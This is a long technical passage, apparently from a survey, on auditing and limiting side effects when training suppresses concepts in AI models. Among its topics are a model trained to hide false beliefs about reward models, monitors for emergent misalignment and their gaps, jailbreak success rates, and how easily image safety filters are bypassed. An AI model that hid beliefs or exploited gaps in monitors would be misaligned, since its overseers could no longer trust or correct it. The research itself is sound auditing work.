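Under the same assumptions, detecting a 5-point shift would take about 630 questions if both models answer the same ones, or 1,570 per model if they answer different ones.

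These standard errors describe uncertainty about other questions of the same kind. The result on the 78 items themselves has no such uncertainty, because the test compares probabilities that the model computes the same way each time. A developer who cares about religious bias in general still needs more items.

Rewording 78 questions ten times doesn't produce 780 independent items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the error by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

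The same paper uses two checks that suit any audit. The first compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. The second is an *equivalence test*, which a developer needs to claim that nothing changed. If the developer decided beforehand that changes under 5 points don't matter, an interval from −2 to +3 supports the claim. An interval from −9 to +8 doesn't, even though it includes zero, because it also includes changes larger than 5 points.

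### Correcting for many tests

If an auditor tests 66 attributes that did not change, each at a 5% significance level, about three will seem to have changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or 97%, if the tests are independent.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 66 = 0.00076. *You've Changed* (2025) uses it when testing many features of a model's text to decide whether the model behind an online service has changed. For confidence intervals with fewer than 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, which gives a nearly identical threshold of 1 − 0.95^(1/66) = 0.00078. Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on a knowledge test and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models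 in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 comparisons.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict than Bonferroni because it aims to limit the share of false alarms among the reported changes, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most 0.05 · k/m, and reports the first k. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the others are above 0.05. Without correction, four changes would be significant. Bonferroni keeps only the first, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three, because 0.012 is below 0.015 but 0.03 is above 0.020. Ong and colleagues used this method, and 33 to 50% of their pairs of behaviours still showed a significant side effect.

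Confirming each finding on fresh prompts also helps. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) simulated searches for patterns in a model's errors when there were none to find. With the Benjamini–Hochberg false discovery rate set to 10%, 4.6 to 6.6% of the searches still found a pattern. Requiring the pattern to reappear in held-out examples lowered this to 1.4 to 1.6%, but it also made real patterns harder to detect. Using their own selection method on audits of 115 to 160 examples, they confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time.

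### Finding changes that nobody listed

To look for unknown changes, an auditor can train a classifier to tell the two models' outputs apart, then test it on answers to prompts it wasn't trained on. If it picks the suppressed model's answer in 55% of 500 new pairs, it is 2.2 standard errors above chance, so the outputs differ somehow. The classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) identified which of five chatbots wrote a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Two versions of one model should be harder to tell apart, but the statistical test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected a change within a single pass through 500 fine-tuning examples.

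Such tests can raise false alarms when only the settings differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks whether an online service runs the advertised model. When its calibration left out certain legitimate penalty settings, it wrongly flagged the developer's own service in up to 26.9% of cases, compared with at most 3.5% when the calibration included them. A classifier also doesn't show what changed, and the difference it detects may be the intended one.

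A language model can propose explanations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from two models to 1,000 prompts by real users. A third model described how each pair of answers differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and the third model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". A judge then checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts without knowing which model it was about. The researchers reported two figures:

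- *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the judge saw the behaviour more in one answer than in the other.
- *Accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis named the right model.

One test used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the model gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. The hypothesis that it gave shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, and the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. An audit limited to harmful advice would have missed the shorter answers, which were the more common change.

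The method failed to detect that a version of Gemma had been trained to assume its users were female, because few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show it. The hypotheses instead described side effects of the fine-tuning, which are useful to someone looking for spillover. One side effect was more invented facts (accuracy 72.0%, frequency 26.5%), meaning that the fine-tuned model invented more on about 19% of the prompts and the original on about 7%. Kempf and colleagues warn that their measures apply only to differences the method has found and don't count the ones it missed.

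Another method, which compared the models' answers using a sparse autoencoder, did about equally well but tended to find low-level differences. Given two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it detected that one used more pipe characters and hyphens, while the language model detected more tables.

Other methods examine what the model computes rather than what it writes. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same ordinary web text. They recorded which tokens the fine-tuning had made more likely at each position, including tokens neither model would have chosen, and counted which came up most often. They applied this to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models and then to hide them. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. For instance,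 "chocolate" pointed to a belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate.

Diff Mining lists tokens that became more likely, which suits detecting amplification. To detect co-suppression, an auditor could swap the two models and list the tokens that became less likely. The choice of text also matters, because a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

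To compare the internal features of the original and edited models, researchers use a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that each feature has a separate vector for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's vector is long for the original model and close to zero for the edited one, the edit has probably removed that feature. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders are biased against finding the features an auditor most wants to find, those that only one model has, because training favors features that help reconstruct both.

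### Persona vectors

Anthropic introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 as a way to follow a character trait inside a model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one. For the trait "evil", the researcher writes one set of instructions that bring the trait out and another that suppress it, and has the model answer the same questions under both. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that score too low on coherence or don't show the intended behaviour. The vector is the difference between the average activations in one layer:

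v = (average with the trait) − (average without it).

To see how training moved the trait, the researcher runs the model on neutral prompts before and after and computes

shift = (average after − average before) · v / |v|.

Anthropic found that these shifts correlated strongly with changes in the traits after fine-tuning. The vectors can also flag data before training. If the answers in a dataset lie much further along the "evil" vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts, training on them will probably push the model that way. A third use is to add the vector of an unwanted trait to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. The added vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it, and in Anthropic's experiments the trait grew less.

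Nghiem and colleagues tested how well a persona vector detects emergent misalignment. They saved copies of four open models throughout 36 fine-tuning runs and counted a copy as dangerous if more than 6% of its relevant answers were misaligned. Of the 468 copies, 217 were dangerous. They compared an "evil" vector with their own method, which combines directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, openness to correction, sycophancy and confidence. They calibrated every method on other training runs.

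| What the monitor measured | Dangerous copies missed | False alarms on safe copies |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The single vector caught nearly all the dangerous copies, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. If only 1% of copies were dangerous, about two thirds of even the best monitor's alarms would be false.

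The monitor raised the alarm before the dangerous behaviour appeared in only four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. It raised the alarm at the same time in 16 and later in four. It also transferred poorly to some new models. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed every dangerous copy before it was recalibrated and 16.4% of them afterwards. Anyone auditing suppression would have to calibrate such a monitor on runs with known spillover, which nobody seems to have done yet.

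### How narrow training moves a persona

In the same experiments, narrow fine-tuning shifted models' traits largely along a single pattern of less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. This pattern accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven measurements across 48 calibration runs. Neither the direction nor the distance of the shift is enough to identify misalignment. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the traits in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the pattern, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Telling these two models apart required the full set of seven measurements.

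*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that the directions linked to broad misalignment existed before any misaligned training. Adding them to an untouched model's activations made it broadly misaligned, and adding them more strongly increased the effect. Keeping them out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. These results come from one model, but they fit the idea that narrow training selects a character the model could already produce.

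Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pre-training, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. An auditor can therefore reasonably use a vector from the original model to measure the model after suppression. However, the early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so a vector can keep working even after the model's representation of the trait has moved. Extracting the vector again after suppression would show how far the representation has moved.

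### What personality questionnaires miss

Asking a model about itself is easier than the other methods, but its answers are weak evidence of how it behaves. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that chatbots actually have, such as adding disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers were highly consistent. Contreras then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing for the same traits. The average correlation between the models' answers and the human ratings was 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variance. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40.

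Human personality tests can't fully explain the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour, since these questions were written for chatbots. The wording of the situations doesn't explain it either, because *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching practical scenarios, and the self-reports of 25 models still predicted their behaviour poorly.

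An audit that uses a language model to rate behaviour also needs some human ratings to check the model's ratings against. In Contreras's study, models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A model's self-report can therefore match another model's rating even when both are wrong about what a person would notice.

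These correlations compare different models, so they don't rule out that a change in one model's answers tracks a change in its behaviour. Testing this would require giving the same model a questionnaire and a behavioural test before and after suppression. Repeating the questions in different forms can expose unstable answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) used three system prompts, three temperature settings (which control the randomness of the output) and three repetitions, for 27 answers to each question. Even stable answers are only evidence of how the model describes itself.

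## How to limit spillover

According to the covariance formula for penalties, suppressing a target concept won't change how often an attribute appears if that attribute is equally common with and without the target. A developer can make the attribute equally common in both cases by training on *matched examples*, which are pairs that differ only in the target.

Suppose a company wants its model to stop joking in medical answers. In its existing data, 80% of the joking answers are warm, compared with 40% of the others. The answers without jokes are therefore colder on average, so training the model to prefer them will also make it colder. The company could instead rewrite each joking answer to remove the joke but keep the same warmth, and train the model to prefer the rewritten version.

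In a simple model of the training, log p(y) = θ·f(y) − log Z, where f(y) lists the features of an answer and θ their weights. Training that increases log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) changes θ in proportion to f(preferred) − f(rejected). If the features are jokes and warmth, that difference averages (0, 0.4) − (1, 0.8) = (−1, −0.4) for the existing answers, so training lowers the weight on warmth as well as the weight on jokes. For the matched pairs, the average is (0, 0.8) − (1, 0.8) = (−1, 0), which leaves the weight on warmth unchanged.

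In a real network, joking and warmth may also share an internal direction, and matched data can't prevent the spillover this causes. Matching also takes a lot of work, because someone has to write the second answer. A language model can do the rewriting, but it may shorten the answer or change something else that nobody checks. Reweighting the existing data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, takes less work but can't supply combinations missing from the data.

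### Warm replies to disagreeable users

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) tried to separate warmth from compliance. Training a model to be warm can make it more willing to help with harmful requests, perhaps because warm replies in ordinary conversations usually also give users what they want.

GPT-4o rewrote about 3,000 conversations in different ways. One version made only the replies warmer, and another made only the users disagreeable (skeptical, blunt and hard to pressure). A combined version paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. These aren't strictly matched examples, since the user's tone and the reply both changed. The table shows how many of 300 harmful requests four small models complied with after training on each version.

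| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Average change in warmth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% | – |
| Warm replies | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% | +0.020 |
| Disagreeable users | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% | 0.000 |
| Both | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% | +0.015 |

The combined version lowered compliance with harmful prompts in all four models compared with warm replies alone, and kept about three quarters of the gain in warmth. Only Llama's drop was statistically significant after correction for the four comparisons. In a second test with other harmful prompts, the combined version did better in three models but worse in Qwen (37.7% compared with 32.1%), although the paper's text reports an improvement in all four. Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, was 1.5 to 3.9 points lower than in the original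 models.

When Cheung and Yang repeated the experiment with mental health conversations, the combined version did better than warm replies alone on both tests in every model. But Qwen still complied with 66% of the 300 harmful requests, up from 51% before training.

It is unclear how much the disagreeable users contributed, because the researchers did not train a model on calming replies to the original users or on the original, unrewritten conversations. They also instructed GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests where necessary, so the calming replies may have taught refusal directly. This can't explain the low compliance after training on disagreeable users alone, because those replies were unchanged. However, training on disagreeable users alone didn't make the models warmer on average.

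The scoring may also favour warm models. It counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of about 30 phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it would miss harmful advice that followed a sympathetic apology.

In Llama, the cosine between the directions for warmth and compliance fell from 0.846 to 0.026 after the combined training, but it also fell to 0.029 after training on warm replies alone. The separation of these directions therefore can't explain why one version was safer.

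### Keeping some toxic text

Removing a concept from the training data can make it harder to suppress cleanly later. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and a rare concept may end up with a direction close to those of unrelated ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define a concept's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other:

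E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a small artificial model with 12 features and only four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. When the researchers gave the model more examples of a rare feature, its entanglement fell towards that of the others.

They then trained language models with 1 billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abuse. To reduce toxicity, they used probes to find the attention heads that best distinguished toxic text from other text, and shifted the activations of 30 of these heads during generation. The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one whose data included 10% toxic text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the loss on ordinary web text.

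| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

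The model trained with toxic data was more toxic before steering, but weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model at almost the same loss. The advantage was less clear with stronger steering. At a loss of about 2.85, the model trained with toxic data did much better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity after steering began to rise again when toxic data made up more than 10% of the training data.

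The benefit also depends on the detoxification method. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the toxic data lowered the ToxiGen score only from 39.3 to 37.6. With *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, the data lowered the score from 38.9 to 27.5.

4chan posts are more informal and argumentative than C4 text, as well as more toxic. Adding the same amount of text from a more polite forum instead would show how much the toxicity contributed. Loss on ordinary web text also can't show whether steering damaged the model's handling of African-American English or words that refer to minorities, as earlier detoxification methods did.

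Experiments with data filtering fit the idea that a model needs some examples of a concept to represent it well. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it.

### What a retain set protects

Many methods protect other behaviour through the training objective instead of the data. They combine a suppression loss with a retain loss, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, write for image generators as

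loss = D(new model on the target, old model on a replacement) + λ · D(new model on the retain set, old model on the retain set).

D measures the difference between two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the retain set. The loss doesn't include concepts outside the retain set, so it protects them only if the model processes them much like a concept in the set.

Suppose a model's response to an input z is w·z, and the developer needs to change w so that the response to the target (1, 0, 0) falls by 1. The smallest change that does this is (−1, 0, 0). If the response to a retained concept at (0.6, 0.8, 0) must also stay the same, the smallest change is (−1, 0.75, 0). All four concepts below have a cosine of 0.6 with the target.

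| Concept | Position | Change without a retain set | Change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Close to the retained concept | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | −0.6 | −0.12 |
| Further away | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| On the other side of the target | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The retain set does not protect the third concept, and it doubles the damage to the fourth. Protecting one concept required turning the change in w away from that concept, which turned the change towards another. A developer who tests only the retained concepts would not notice the added damage.

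*Beyond Text Prompts* treats retention as a constraint instead of a penalty. The edited model must assign about the same average log-probability to images for harmless prompts as the original did. But the average can stay the same while individual concepts get worse. If the developer erases guns, a gain on landscapes could offset a loss on cameras, which are shaped more like guns. The paper therefore proposes a separate test for harmless concepts that resemble the target or appear in similar settings.

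For language models, the retain loss is often a KL penalty:

loss = task loss + λ · KL(new model's answers, original model's answers).

A KL penalty covers every attribute of the answers, including those nobody listed, but only on the prompts where the developer computes it. It also doesn't cancel correlations between attributes. As with reward training, the best solution to a suppression loss with a KL penalty follows the earlier penalty formula, so attributes that usually accompany the target still decline with it. The penalty should therefore prevent drift better than it prevents co-suppression.

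### Six fine-tuning objectives

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on Llama 3.1 8B and four other open models, using harmless tasks in mathematics, engineering, cybersecurity and law. Their results concern the drift that any long training can cause, because they did not suppress anything. They measured this drift with questions designed to reveal Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The table gives the results for Llama after training on school mathematics.

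| Objective | Difference from ordinary training | Effect on the three traits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | Largest increase |
| DPO | Trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones | Clear increase |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds requests for bad behaviour to half of the prompts | About the same as supervised fine-tuning |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Puts a "safe" or "unsafe" label before each prompt | Smaller increase |
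| ORPO | Combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference for safe answers | No significant change |
| KL penalty | Penalises differences from the original model | No significant change |

The increases became clear only after training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Safety examples alone can't explain ORPO's stability, because the traits still increased under DPO, which also used them. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's supervised term keeps the answers closer to the original distribution. The KL result is surprising because the penalty's weight was only 0.001, so it would be worth repeating with several weights.

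Developers can use *inoculation prompting* when they can't remove a bad behaviour from the training data. They instruct the model to show the behaviour during training and drop the instruction afterwards, so that the model learns to behave badly only when asked. Anthropic used the same idea in its experiment with cheating on coding tasks, and adding a persona vector during training works in a similar way. Inoculation prompting didn't prevent drift in this comparison, but the training answers were mostly correct solutions to harmless tasks, so there was little bad behaviour for the instruction to apply to. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the method works when the data are bad.

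The objectives that prevented drift had drawbacks. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, Llama solved 60.0% of the problems with ORPO and 73.5% with inoculation prompting. Attempts to get around its safeguards succeeded at similar rates, 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. Averaged over all lengths of mathematics training, the success rate was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning, 10.1% with inoculation prompting and 11.5% with the KL penalty. A stable personality on a questionnaire therefore didn't guarantee resistance to attack. The averages also don't support the researchers' claim that inoculation prompting consistently makes models more robust than supervised fine-tuning does.

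### Finding the concepts that need protection

When developers erase a concept from an image generator, they often try to preserve its output for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo". Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, found that this does little to protect other concepts. Erasing nudity changed pictures of "women" and "men" more than pictures for many neutral words. Preserving "person" limited the damage better than preserving an empty prompt.

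Their method looks for the most vulnerable concept as training proceeds:

1. The program searches a vocabulary for the concept a whose noise prediction the edit has changed most.
2. It adjusts the weights to move the target's prediction towards that of a neutral prompt, and a's prediction back towards the original.
3. It repeats the search, because protecting one concept may expose another.

In symbols, the program chooses the new weights to minimise, and a to maximise,

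|ε_new(c) − ε_old(neutral)|² + λ · |ε_new(a) − ε_old(a)|².

When the researchers let the search move freely through the embedding space, it soon settled on a background in the object's colours instead of a meaningful concept, so they restricted it to weighted mixtures of real words.

This approach still replaces the target with a neutral prompt. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, showed that the choice of replacement also matters. They erased objects such as the English springer, a breed of dog, trying several replacements for each. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but left too much of the target intact. An unrelated object did about as much damage as an empty prompt. A close relative, such as another spaniel, worked best.

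Replacing the target concept with a similar one limits spillover. Erasing a single concept from cross-attention moves every other concept in proportion to W_old·(r − c), where c is the target's embedding and r is the replacement's. If both embeddings have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.63 when their cosine is 0.8, and 1.34 when it is 0.1. If W_old stretches all directions equally, the closer replacement moves the other concepts about half as far.

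The newer method, AGE, chooses the replacement automatically and also preserves it. The table shows the results of erasing five of ten kinds of object at once from Stable Diffusion v1.4, averaged over four choices of the five.

| Method | Erased objects still recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| ESD | 4.5% | 41.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 1.6% | 44.2% |
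| MACE | 0.7% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial preservation | 1.4% | 55.2% |
| AGE | 1.9% | 73.6% |

AGE preserved the other objects almost completely but erased slightly less effectively than most of the alternatives. UCE did the most damage here, though it did the least in the benchmarks that erased one object at a time, so the ranking of methods depends on how much the developer erases.

Neither new method was best at everything. When the researchers erased artists' styles, pictures in other artists' styles matched their prompts slightly better after UCE, but UCE also removed less of the target style. Some concepts were easily damaged whichever replacement was used. The original model drew a recognisable oboe or bell cote (a small structure that holds a church bell) only about 60% of the time, and erasing almost anything made both worse. Developers should therefore test concepts that the model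 already draws unreliably, even if they are unrelated to the target.

### Null-space constraints

The linear example above held one concept completely still. A *null-space constraint* does this for a whole list. If the columns of R are the embeddings to preserve, and ΔW is the change that would erase the target, the developer applies

ΔW · P, where P = I − R(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ.

Since P·R = 0, the keys and values for every preserved embedding stay exactly the same. UCE, by contrast, only penalises changes to the keys and values of the concepts on its preservation list. Zhang and colleagues cite an erasure method that uses constrained projections for this purpose.

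Each independent embedding that is preserved exactly leaves the edit one fewer dimension to change. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has embeddings of 768 numbers, so preserving 768 independent embeddings would make any edit impossible. Even one preserved embedding may leave little of the target outside the preserved space if the two are similar. If their cosine is s, only √(1 − s²) of the target's length remains, which is 0.8 for s = 0.6 but 0.14 for s = 0.99. When little remains, the edit has to be much larger to erase the target, and a larger edit does more damage to concepts that aren't preserved.

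The guarantee also applies to embeddings, not words. The embedding of "donkey" depends on the words before it, so it differs between "a donkey" and "a sleeping donkey", and preserving one embedding doesn't fully preserve the other.

### Sibling concepts as counterfactuals

*SELECT* uses related concepts both as replacements and as a retain set. These concepts are *siblings* of the target, which belong to the same category but lack its defining features. If the target is a corgi, for example, a sibling could be another breed of dog. A language model proposes candidates, and the program rejects those that share too many associations with the target. It then picks the sibling that fits most naturally into the target's prompts as the replacement, and uses the best of the remaining siblings as the retain set.

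Zhang and colleagues added this procedure to SPEED, an existing erasure method, and erased nine concepts. The table shows how often a classifier recognised each kind of concept afterwards.

| Replacement | Target | Synonyms and variants | Neighbouring concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| General word, such as "sky" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
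| Sibling, with other siblings retained | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

Using siblings as replacements mainly improved erasure. The method removed the target almost completely, while neighbouring concepts survived about as often as with other replacements. The results were less favourable for celebrities. With the erasure method MACE, using siblings reduced recognition of the erased people from 2.5% to 1.6%, but the published combined scores imply that recognition of the others also fell, from about 79% to 77%.

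### Keeping refusals stable across personas

A developer can also restrict training to a few directions in a model's activations. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, used this method to stop an assigned persona from changing a model's refusals. For instance, telling a model that it is a pediatrician, or that it is bold and decisive, can change whether it refuses a given request.

Cao compared a model's activations on harmful prompts with and without each of 12 such traits, and found the four directions along which the differences varied most. They captured 77 to 79% of the variation. Cao then fine-tuned the model to minimise

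|U · (h_new(x, trait) − h_old(x, no trait))|² / |h_old(x, no trait)|²

on both harmful and harmless prompts, where h is the activation in one layer and the rows of U are the four directions. The loss ignores differences in all other directions, so the model can still write like a pediatrician.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by a trait, harmful requests | 12.4% → 5.7% | 9.1% → 4.0% | 18.1% → 4.7% |
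| Decisions changed by a trait, harmless requests | 11.4% → 4.5% | 21.0% → 7.5% | 20.3% → 7.7% |
| Harmful requests refused, no trait | 71.4% → 77.8% | 93.9% → 97.4% | 77.0% → 91.8% |
| Harmless requests refused, no trait | 14.0% → 15.5% | 22.0% → 23.0% | 25.4% → 24.1% |
| Accuracy on general tests | 52.8% → 52.7% | 69.5% → 70.0% | 69.9% → 69.9% |

Refusals also became more stable for three traits that Cao left out of training. The choice of directions mattered, since with four random directions Llama refused 22.0% of the harmless requests and its general accuracy fell to 50.9%.

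The training had some spillover of its own, because the models also refused more harmful requests when they had no assigned trait. Cao did not measure how strongly the models still expressed their traits, so a bold character may have become less bold.

This method protects refusals from changes in personality, but refusal training can also change the personality. A developer could try a similar loss during refusal training, teaching the model to refuse while keeping its activations fixed along the trait directions. That would work only if the directions for refusal and for the traits are different enough.

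### When the two can't be separated

If suppressing the target always moves the attribute too, the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The penalty formula gives the exchange rate. As the penalty grows, the attribute falls at a rate of Cov(a, c) and the target at a rate of Var(c), so each unit of the target removed costs

Cov(a, c) / Var(c)

units of the attribute. In the photographs from the filtering example, this is 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44, so each percentage point of nudity removed also removes 0.44 points of beach scenes.

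Reweighting can restore the beaches, but if the filter had flagged 95% of the beach photographs instead of 30%, each one left would need 19 times the weight of the other photographs, and the model would train repeatedly on the same few beaches. It may then be better to accept fewer beaches or a less strict filter. As suppression gets stronger, each further reduction in the concept can also cause more spillover, as it did when ESD removed the last traces of nudity from Stable Diffusion.

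Narrower methods can avoid some of this spillover by suppressing the target only where it does harm. For example, Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that label each training text with its toxicity instead of deleting any of the data. A developer can then ask for non-toxic text in the prompt. These methods lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only slightly on RealToxicityPrompts, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. A content moderator who needs examples can still prompt the model for toxic text, but so can anyone else who controls the prompt.

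An instruction in the prompt is narrower still, because it doesn't change the model's weights and affects only the conversations that contain it. OpenAI used one for the goblins in Codex. An instruction can still cause spillover within those conversations, as with Claude's missing em dashes.

An output filter checks each finished answer and blocks those that contain the target concept. Every answer it lets through is what the model would have written without the filter, so the filter can't make the model colder or worse at drawing hands. The answers it blocks by mistake can still be mainly those with correlated attributes, such as answers written in a dialect or answers to harmless questions about biology. But developers can correct a filter without retraining the model.

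Filters are also easier to remove. Bui and colleagues warn that users can easily bypass them, and cite an online tutorial on removing a safety filter in five seconds. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can prevent users from removing the filter and leave what the model learned about anatomy intact. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, and then has to choose between damaging the model's pictures of people and accepting that some users will generate nudity.
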